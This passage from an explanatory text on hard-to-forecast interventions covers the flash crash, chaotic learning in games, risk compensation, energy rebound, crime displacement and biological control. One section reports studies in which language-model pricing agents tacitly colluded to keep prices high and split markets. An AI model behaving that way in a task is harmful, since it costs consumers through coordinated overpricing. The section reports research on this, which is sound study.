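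Investigators still disagreed about the causes years later. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price before slower traders could. In 2015 the American government blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a London trader it accused of placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order for the E-mini, millisecond by millisecond, and found it highly unlikely that Sarao had contributed. His orders were far from the current price, and on other days such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that the fund's sale, at a time when traders were already nervous, was enough to explain the crash.

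Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of share trades had been arriving later and later. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports started to be labelled as late. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so either the pause or the labels could have helped restore confidence. Nobody can rerun the day to find out, and researchers did not have the specifications of the trading programs involved.

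### Programs that learn from one another

The book sellers' programs had fixed rules, but many newer systems adjust their rules as they gain experience. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that two such learners can be unpredictable together even at rock-paper-scissors. Each simulated player gradually makes more use of the moves that earn more than its average. If the first player uses move $i$ a fraction $x_i$ of the time, that fraction changes at the rate

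$$\dot x_i=x_i\,\big[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay\big],$$

where $(Ay)_i$ is what move $i$ earns against the second player's current mix of moves $y$, and $x\cdot Ay$ is what the first player's whole mix earns. The second player learns in the same way.

When a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, the players' habits cycle in regular patterns. If each tie instead gives the first player half a point and takes half a point from the second, some starting points lead to chaos. In one series of runs, learning was chaotic when the first player began by choosing paper 1, 2, 3 or 4 per cent of the time, but regular at 5 per cent. In the most chaotic run, a small difference in starting habits doubled about every 11 units of the model's time.

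The long-run average remains easy to forecast in this game, since both players earn what they would by choosing every move equally often. That does not hold for all learners. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among learners whose interests largely coincide, and finds that they keep failing to coordinate and do worse on average than they would at equilibrium, the state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

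To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. The players keep a running score $Q_i$ for each move and choose moves with high scores more often:

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\pi_i(t),\qquad x_i(t)\propto e^{\beta Q_i(t)}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is what move $i$ would earn on average against the opponent's current mix of moves, $\alpha$ is the share of the old score that the player forgets at each step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly scores affect choices. Learning tended to settle when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. It usually became chaotic when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

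The formula suggests that a long memory makes things worse because players react more strongly to small advantages, and their opponents then react just as strongly to the change. Against an opponent who never changes, a move's score settles at its payoff divided by $\alpha$, so a move that earns 1 more than another becomes $e^{\beta/\alpha}$ times as likely. With $\beta=0.01$, that is 2.7 times if players forget 1 per cent of the score at each step, but 22,000 times if they forget 0.1 per cent.

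Adding players also makes learning less likely to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated the boundary for games with very many moves. When the payoffs of the $p$ players are unrelated, learning settles only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

The right-hand side is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred, so ten players have to forget about three times as fast as two. A reviewer who has seen two learning programs settle down together therefore can't assume that ten copies will.

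These results cover one family of learning rules in games with random payoffs, and real markets are not random. According to Galla and Farmer, the memory and responsiveness people show in laboratory experiments suggest that they may be near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used small games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even when each player has only two moves, but acknowledges that real players would probably change their way of learning as the game went on. Sato and colleagues had already conjectured in 2002 that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, because a clever player can exploit an opponent who learns in a regular pattern.

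### High prices without an agreement

Learning programs that do settle may settle on an outcome that harms everyone else. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price $a$ in each situation $s$, where the situation is the prices that all sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates one entry:

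$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The profit just earned is $\pi$, the new situation is $s'$, the weight on the latest result is $\eta$ and the weight on future profit is $\delta$. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random price.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. The programs typically charged much more than the competitive price and somewhat less than a monopolist would. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one program undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then returned gradually to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they could not communicate. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 dollars a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts might earn 15 dollars for a day, but if the rival's response brings this down to 5 dollars for the next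 three days, the seller ends up 10 dollars worse off than if it had kept the high price. Prices were lower with three or four sellers, but still well above the competitive level.

The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 200,000 rounds would take almost 550 years, though at one a minute they would take less than five months. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm with the same settings, and starting it at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would do better. That much coordination suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

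Language models largely avoid these difficulties, because they need no training in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of language-model agents in everyday words to maximise long-term profit. They gave each agent both sellers' past prices and its own sales, but did not tell it how customers would respond or that its rival was a program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues found the same result with GPT-5.2, with sellers of unequal strength, and with different pricing programs competing.

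The agents' prices depended on how their instructions were worded. When the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When the prompt instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a session and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more.

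Language-model agents can also keep prices up by avoiding competition with each other. In a simulated market with several products, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) finds that they divide the products between them.

Some evidence from real markets comes from Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, so a trial at one station would not have revealed the increase.

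### Safeguards that need no forecast

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far too fast, whatever the reason. The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 was one, and the E-mini recovered after it, although it is uncertain how much the pause helped because trade reports were delayed. No market-wide circuit breaker was triggered that day. From June 2010, exchanges therefore halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, which gathers buyers and sellers before trading resumes. They prefer this to taxes or limits on fast trading because they expect traders to pass on the cost of those measures.

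A circuit breaker can fail if it covers only part of a market. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other companies. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders then went to other trading venues, possibly with fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new rules did not prevent another disruption on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares.

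A rate limit restricts how much a program may do in a given time. The mutual fund's 9 per cent rule was a kind of rate limit, but the limit could rise with other programs' trading. A fixed limit of 250 contracts a minute would have kept the fund from selling faster as the volume rose. But the sale would then have taken five hours, leaving the fund exposed to falling prices in the meantime, which is probably why funds dislike such limits.

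Neither safeguard would stop the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, because the programs' high prices are steady. To detect that the prices are too high, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which requires information about costs and customers.

### Testing programs together

Testing every combination of programs soon becomes impossible. Twenty programs form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups, and an owner may update any of them the next day. But a reviewer can sometimes impose a rule on each program that also protects the combination. If no pricing program may charge more than its rival, each one multiplies its rival's price by at most 1, so no loop of such programs can drive prices up as the book sellers' programs did. The rule would forbid bordeebook's strategy, and sellers would need a minimum price to avoid undercutting each other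 down to nothing. The rule would also let both sellers keep matching a price that was already high.

For other dangers, the reviewer has to run the programs together. The reviewer could run a new pricing program against copies of itself and the programs already in use, then force one program to cut its price and see whether the others punish it. The reviewer could also repeat a run with a tiny change in the opening prices and see how soon the two runs diverge. Neither test requires knowing how the programs work inside. But competitors usually keep their programs secret, and Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat publication as a way of communicating with competitors. A regulator that collected the programs in confidence could run the tests without that risk.

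## Behaviour that offsets an intervention

People can cancel part of a plan's effect without reading a forecast or changing their expectations about policy. A driver with better brakes may go faster, a family in a newly insulated house may turn up the heating, and a burglar who sees a guard on one street may try the next. A reviewer can often foresee these responses, but predicting how much they will change the plan's effect is much harder.

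### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of an intervention's expected effect that is cancelled by the responses it provokes:

$$\text{offset}=1-\frac{\text{actual effect}}{\text{expected effect}}.$$

The expected effect of an intervention is what it would achieve if everyone kept behaving as before. For example, a new road safety rule might have an expected effect of saving 100 lives a year.

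| Lives actually saved | Offset | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | −10 per cent | Negative offset (the responses help) |
| 100 | 0 | No offset |
| 70 | 30 per cent | Partial offset |
| 0 | 100 per cent | Full offset |
| −20 | 120 per cent | Backfire |

Nobody can observe the expected effect directly, so in practice it comes from an engineer's calculation or a laboratory test. If this estimate is too high, the formula gives a positive offset even if nobody changed their behaviour. A convincing case for an offset therefore also needs evidence that behaviour changed.

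### Safer cars and riskier driving

Risk compensation means taking more risks because something has made them less dangerous. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the American government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other car safety features mandatory in the mid to late 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules had not changed the death rate on the roads. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he said he was most confident of this result. He suggested that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks.

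Suppose that 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists die each year, and that safety features cut an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 per cent. If drivers then take less care and have 21 per cent more crashes, about 33,900 occupants and 6,100 others die, and the total is still about 40,000. The features don't protect pedestrians, so a rise in pedestrian deaths suggests that people are driving less carefully. Peltzman reported this pattern of fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them.

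Later studies produced different estimates of the effect. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found an offset much smaller than the engineering benefit. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) suggested that the offset was large, though its estimates were imprecise.

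People may be more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous, so states with more belt use could have more deaths even if belts made nobody careless. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, dealt with this by studying the laws that made belts compulsory, which American states introduced at different times from 1984 on. The laws raised belt use for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous the roads were that year. In a simple comparison, states with more belt use had more deaths inside cars and, as Peltzman's theory predicts, outside them. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no clear effect on deaths outside them.

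One study estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's estimate was 5,536. If careless driving explained the whole gap, it would have offset 46 to 73 per cent of the expected benefit. But more careless driving should also have killed more pedestrians, and pedestrian deaths did not rise. The government's estimate may instead have been too high. For example, observers counted belts in daylight, and some drivers who wore belts then may not have worn them at night, when many fatal crashes happen.

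*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and the benefit did not fade in later years. Most of its calculations again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. But when it weighted states by population, a switch to stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four calculations. Drivers may therefore compensate somewhat by taking more risks, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

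The offset may be larger for other safety features. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a full offset in Formula One racing between 1963 and 1973, where safer cars did not change the number of driver casualties on average. But racing drivers gain much more from speed than ordinary drivers, who may hardly think about the seat belt after fastening it.

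### Pills that prevent HIV

Some doctors worried that men who took daily pills to prevent HIV infection would stop using condoms. The PROUD trial in England, reported in 2015, enrolled 544 men who have sex with men and gave the pills to about half of them immediately and to the rest a year later. Everyone knew who was taking the pills, which makes the trial a better test of risk compensation than a placebo trial, in which no participant can be sure of being protected.

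While the second group waited, 20 of its men caught HIV, compared with three in the first group, whose infection rate was 86 per cent lower. Some men on the pills seemed to take more risks, but other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups. The pills do not prevent these other infections, which makes them a useful check on risk-taking, like pedestrian deaths. Some later studies of men taking the pills outside trials found more of these infections, so compensation may be greater in ordinary use.

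### Efficiency and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making at least 30 times as much iron. Efficiency made iron cheaper, but railways and new factories would have increased demand for it anyway, so these figures don't show how much of the extra coal use was due to efficiency.

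Economists now call the share of an expected energy saving that people's responses cancel the rebound effect. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, distinguish three kinds:

- Direct rebound happens when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper to run, such as driving further in a more efficient car.
- Indirect rebound happens when they spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight.
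- Economy-wide rebound also includes changes in prices, production and growth. If efficient cars lower the price of oil, for example, other people may burn more of it.

Direct rebound depends on how strongly people respond to the price of the service. Let $S$ be the amount of the service, such as kilometres driven, and let $\varepsilon$ be the number of kilometres per litre of fuel. Then energy use $E$ and the fuel cost of a kilometre $P_S$ are

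$$E=\frac{S}{\varepsilon},\qquad P_S=\frac{P_E}{\varepsilon},$$

where $P_E$ is the price of fuel. The price elasticity of demand, $\eta$, is the percentage by which $S$ changes when $P_S$ rises by 1 per cent. It is normally negative. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the cost of a kilometre falls by about 1 per cent and people drive $|\eta|$ per cent further. For small changes, fuel use therefore changes by

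$$\frac{\Delta E}{E}\approx\frac{\Delta S}{S}-\frac{\Delta\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=-(1-|\eta|)\,\frac{\Delta\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If nobody drove further, fuel use would fall by the full $\Delta\varepsilon/\varepsilon$. The direct rebound therefore equals $|\eta|$, the size of the price elasticity. With an elasticity of −0.1, a 10 per cent improvement in efficiency reduces fuel use by 9 per cent. Backfire requires demand to grow by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in cost, as Jevons believed demand for iron had.

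Suppose that insulation should cut a household's heating energy by 20 per cent and the rebound is 30 per cent. The actual saving is then

$$20\times(1-0.3)=14\text{ per cent}.$$

The elasticity formula is only approximate for a change this large. If the elasticity stays at −0.3 throughout, the saving comes to 14.5 per cent.

### How large is the rebound?

Researchers seldom measure how people respond to efficiency itself. The energy economist Steve Sorrell explains in the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound* that they usually measure how far people drive when the cost per mile changes, which depends on fuel prices as well as efficiency. This can overestimate the rebound, because efficient equipment often costs more to buy, leaving people with less to spend on using it. People who expect to drive a lot also tend to choose efficient cars, so their driving is partly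 a cause of the efficiency rather than a result of it. But studies that measure only distance miss the part of the rebound that comes from people buying heavier cars.

The rebound also depends on which households get the improvement. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that it should shrink quickly once a house is warmer than about 22°C, and that it tends to be larger in poorer households, which often can't afford to heat their homes fully. An estimate from well-heated houses could therefore be much too low for a programme aimed at cold ones.

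Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009), in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect*, concluded that direct rebound for household energy in rich countries should generally be below 30 per cent. *Living up to expectations* estimates combined direct and indirect rebound for British households at 63 per cent for gas, 53 per cent for electricity and 46 per cent for vehicle fuel. It attributes most of this to people using more of the cheaper service.

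*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of the rebound across whole economies, most of which estimated it at 50 per cent or more. In a presentation of these results, Brockway and Sorrell (2021) give an average rebound of 58 per cent for the 21 studies that modelled all the markets in an economy, and 71 per cent for the 12 that used other methods.

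These economy-wide figures are much less certain than those for driving or heating. Nobody can observe the same economy without the improvement, so researchers must simulate it, and the result depends on assumptions such as how easily firms can replace workers or machines with energy. Brockway and colleagues could not combine the studies statistically because their methods differed too much. They point out that world energy use has grown along with economic output for decades. A large rebound could help explain this, but a growing economy would probably use more energy anyway.

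This uncertainty matters for climate plans. Brockway and colleagues found that 9 of 15 scenarios for world energy use assume that the energy needed per unit of output will fall by more than 2.4 per cent a year in the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. The models behind these scenarios leave out many of the ways rebound can happen, so they may underestimate future energy use.

### When police guard one street

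If police guard one street, offenders may move to another, return when the police leave or commit a different kind of crime. Criminologists call this displacement. In Newark, New Jersey, extra patrols along one corridor reduced violence there. Violence also fell in the surrounding blocks and at hours when the patrols were off duty, but robbery appeared to move to those blocks and hours.

A fall in crime outside the guarded place or time is called a diffusion of benefits, and it makes the offset negative. It may happen because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols end. Also, many crimes result from a passing quarrel or opportunity, and someone who misses the opportunity may not look for another.

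Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. These contained 574 checks for displacement (crime moving) or diffusion (benefits spreading). Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion in 27 per cent. Where crime moved, the increase was on average smaller than the original reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that these counts are only a rough guide, because they include any result consistent with displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations were too weak to establish either.

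Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places. The studies reported noteworthy reductions in crime in 62 of 78 tests. The reviewers could calculate the effect on surrounding areas for 40 tests. Crime there tended to fall in 29 and rise in 11. Only one rise was statistically significant, in a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia that still prevented more violent crime than it displaced.

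Displaced crime is easy to miss, however, because it can spread thinly over a large area. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) tried to detect it with a much larger experiment in Bogotá, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale*. For eight months, police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 streets chosen at random from 1,919 with crime problems. Some streets also got better lighting and cleaning. The researchers tracked reported crime on these streets and on nearly 78,000 others within 250 metres.

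The programme prevented an estimated 100 crimes on the treated streets but increased crime across the city by an estimated 800. If so, about 900 crimes moved or were added elsewhere, roughly one for every 90 nearby streets, which is too few for a study of a few blocks to detect. Property crime rose by an estimated 990 and violent crime fell by an estimated 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. A thief who needs money has a reason to try another street, while someone who avoids a fight may have no reason to start one elsewhere.

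If we count the 100 crimes prevented on the treated streets as the expected effect, the offset in Bogotá was 900 per cent. But the data are also consistent with no change in total crime, or even a fall of 2 to 3 per cent. Dividing by a small and uncertain number produces extreme offsets, so a reviewer should also ask for the net change and its margin of error.

Blattman and colleagues argue that earlier studies were too small to rule out large displacement. Half had fewer than about 30 places in each group, and some looked for displacement only one or two blocks away. Braga and colleagues, whose review includes the Bogotá study, reply that many of its experimental streets were adjacent, so patrols on one probably affected the comparison streets too. They also criticise how the study divided crimes into violent and property crime. The Bogotá study gives good reason to doubt that benefits always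 spread, but it doesn't show that crime usually moves elsewhere.

### Approving a plan when the offset is uncertain

A reviewer often doesn't need to know the exact offset. If a plan would bring benefits $B$ without any offset and costs $C$, it is worth carrying out as long as

$$\text{offset}<1-\frac{C}{B}.$$

For example, an insulation programme that costs 6 million pounds and should save 10 million pounds' worth of fuel breaks even at a rebound of 40 per cent. If good evidence from similar houses puts the rebound between 10 and 30 per cent, the reviewer can approve it. If the range is 10 to 60 per cent, a trial in a few hundred houses may be worth the delay.

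This calculation counts every offset as a loss, but some offsets benefit people. A family that uses some of the energy it saves to heat a cold bedroom is better off, even though it saves less fuel. When a burglary moves to the next street, however, someone else is harmed. Even a small offset can be unfair if the people who bear it, such as pedestrians when cars are made safer for their occupants, get none of the benefit.

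Most of the measured offsets for road safety, energy and policing are below 100 per cent, so such a plan will most likely bring a smaller benefit rather than harm. Backfire is more plausible when people gain a lot by responding and can do so easily. A reviewer can look for it by monitoring something the plan does not protect, such as pedestrians, other infections or the streets outside the patrol area. The trial has to be large enough to detect a thinly spread effect and long enough for people to adapt, since a household may turn up its heating the same evening but not buy a larger house for years.

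Planners can also make an intervention harder to offset. In Rajasthan, India, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes. Checkpoints that stayed in one place had no clear effect on accidents, while those that moved between several places reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent.

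## Ecological and evolutionary responses to interventions

Plants, animals and microbes can undo a plan without knowing about it, unlike drunk drivers, who must know about a police checkpoint to avoid it. Adding or removing a species affects its prey, predators and competitors. If a plan kills most members of a species, the survivors pass on any heritable traits that helped them survive.

### Cane toads in Australia

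In 1935 Reg Mungomery, an entomologist working for the Queensland government, brought cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose grubs damage sugar cane. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that he brought 101 toads and that Australians then released thousands of their offspring. Nigel Turvey writes in The Conversation's *Everyone agreed* that the sugar industry, Australia's main scientific body and the prime minister all backed the plan. Biological control, the use of one living thing against another, had a good reputation because an imported moth had recently brought the prickly-pear cactus under control.

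The retired entomologist Walter Froggatt was the only opponent to speak out publicly. He warned that the toads might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias". Mungomery himself had written a year earlier that a false step in biological control could be disastrous.

One flaw in the plan could have been known at the time, because toads stay on the ground, while the grubs live in the soil and the adult beetles fly. *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the release. It suggests that the toads helped the beetles by eating ants and poisoning lizards that preyed on the beetles.

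The planners did not understand how poisonous the toads would be to native predators. Toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, and their arrival cuts populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, by over 90 per cent. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) found no sign of recovery at most sites, although toads had occupied some for up to 80 years. The lace monitor, a similar lizard on the east coast, was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more small mammals to eat instead. A reviewer in 1935 could have discovered the poison by feeding toads to a few captive lizards, but this would not have shown which wild populations would collapse.

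### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

In the 1970s, cats on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, were killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, and rabbits were stripping the vegetation. Rangers began releasing Myxoma virus against the rabbits in 1978 and killed the last cat in 2000. The best counts are over 350,000 rabbits in the late 1970s, under 30,000 in the 1980s and about 221,000 in 2005 (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014, *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*). By 2007 the rabbits had altered the vegetation on nearly 40 per cent of the island, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*.

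Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of cats for the increase in rabbits on Macquarie Island. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the supply of the virus used to control the rabbits had become irregular in 1999, and that production had stopped after a final batch in October 2000. They also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. By the Bergstrom team's estimate, the cats could eat at most 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 surviving females could produce almost 40,000 young in a year.

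Bergstrom's team replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. Their analysis accounted for how much virus the rangers had released each year and still attributed 20,000 to 40,000 extra rabbits to the loss of the cats. But the cats disappeared just as the virus supply was failing, so the data can hardly separate the two causes. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Watching Macquarie Island transform after a massive intervention* attributes the increase to both, and to regrown vegetation that gave the rabbits more food. This explanation seems the most plausible.

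In their 1996 plan for removing the cats, the managers noted that rabbits might increase, and they set aside money for the virus. They did not foresee how large the increase would be or that they would run out of virus. Even without forecasting rabbit numbers, a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the virus supply stopped.

The plan did help the seabirds, and grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 for the first time in over 80 years. The managers later eradicated the rabbits, rats and mice too, with 24.7 million Australian dollars of government funding. Springer (2016) reports in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* that the vegetation is recovering. Springer worked for the island's managers and sided with them in the dispute.

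### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate sparrows because they eat grain. Sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a young bird's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao Zedong about this, citing a Prussian king who had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered pest outbreaks and had to import more birds, but Mao went ahead. According to official records, people killed two billion sparrows, though VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) notes that researchers doubt the figure because local officials had reasons to exaggerate.

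*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from the campaign against sparrows by comparing counties whose climate and landscape suited the birds with counties that suited them less. Harvests in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1958. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Nationally, this accounts for about a fifth of the harvest lost in the famine of 1959 to 1961. The paper attributes almost 2 million deaths to the campaign, about 6.5 per cent of the famine's total.

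The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for harvests. Deaths rose clearly in sparrow-friendly counties in 1960, but over 1958 to 1961 the effect is statistically clear on only one of the paper's two measures of how well a county suited sparrows. Nobody recorded insect numbers. The loss of sparrows would probably not have killed so many people by itself. The state took more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because it wrongly expected their harvests to grow, so the forecast itself added to the harm.

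The government stopped killing sparrows in 1960, but by then few were left. It reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

### How often biological control goes wrong

Famous disasters are a biased sample of interventions. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reviewed all 457 species, mostly insects, that people had deliberately released against weeds by 2008. Of these, 13.1 per cent had attacked native or useful plants. The share fell from 18.2 per cent of species first released by 1960 to 9.9 per cent of those released from 1991 to 2008, though the evidence for a fall is not quite strong enough to rule out chance.

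Over the same period, scientists improved host-specificity testing, in which they offer the insect a range of plants before release to see which it will attack. Early tests, if anyone did them, mainly covered crops. From about 1990, tests increasingly included plants native to the country of release. There were only four cases in which an insect harmed a plant that tests had indicated it would not harm. In almost all the other unpredicted cases, nobody had tested the plant.

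Whether a released species will control its target is harder to predict. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives failure rates of 74 per cent against insects and related pests and 62 per cent against weeds. Several releases against the same weed make success more likely, and a summary by EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, reports at least some control of 65.7 per cent of targeted weeds.

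Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses*, cite a count of only ten harmful outcomes from more than 2,000 species released against all kinds of pest. They also simulated how two imported wasps affected the mealybug that was destroying cassava crops in Africa. The model correctly shows one wasp controlling the pest and the other contributing little. But they already knew the outcome when they built the model, so a forecast made before a release would be a much better test.

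The low count of harmful outcomes may partly reflect a lack of monitoring. *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* argues that researchers rarely check for indirect effects or for harm to species unrelated to the target. Host-specificity tests show what an introduced species will eat, but the cane toad did much of its damage to animals that tried to eat it. Excessive caution, however, can keep out useful species. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, examined five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably approve none of them today.

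### Chaos in ecosystems

Even a complete list of who eats whom would not let a reviewer predict every population. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) describes plankton from the Baltic Sea kept in a laboratory tank under constant conditions for more than six years. The numbers of each species kept rising and falling, often by a factor of a thousand or more. The Lyapunov exponent was about 0.06 per day, so small errors doubled roughly every 12 days, and forecasts were useful for only 15 to 30 days.

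Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, tested records of 172 wild populations with newer methods and found evidence of such chaos in more than 30 per cent. Ecologists had thought it was rare, and traditional models, which predict a population from its own size alone, detected it in less than 10 per cent. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals. Among chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent fell in inverse proportion to the sixth root of body mass, so the population of an animal a million times heavier can be predicted about ten times further ahead, other things being equal.

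Many of these records are short and noisy, so the exact share is uncertain. But a reviewer should be wary of any plan that assumes a steady population, such as one that allows the same fish catch every year. Natural swings can also hide an intervention's effects, as with Hurricane Esther. Scientists did not publish a survey of the toads' effects on Australian wildlife until 1975, and they still sometimes struggle to separate those effects from ordinary fluctuations.

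### The arithmetic of resistance

Cane toads also evolved as they spread. The fastest toads reach new territory first and breed with each other there, and their offspring inherit their speed. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the invasion accelerated from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year. Anyone forecasting from the early speed would have expected the toads to take a century to cover 1,500 kilometres, a distance they cover in 25 years at the later speed.

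Selection works faster still when people try to kill a species. Suppose that one bacterium in a million can resist a drug, and that treatment halves the survival of the others relative to the resistant ones. The odds of resistance, meaning the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one, then double every generation. In general, if $p_t$ is the resistant share after $t$ generations and $s$ is the relative survival of susceptible organisms,

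$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^t.$$

| Generations of treatment | Resistant share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent |
| 15 | 3 per cent |
| 17 | 12 per cent |
| 20 | 51 per cent |
| 23 | 89 per cent |

For half of the time nearly every organism is still susceptible, so a trial lasting ten generations would make the drug look almost perfect. When resistance starts out rare, it reaches half the population after about

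$$t_{1/2}\approx\frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{\ln(1/s)}$$

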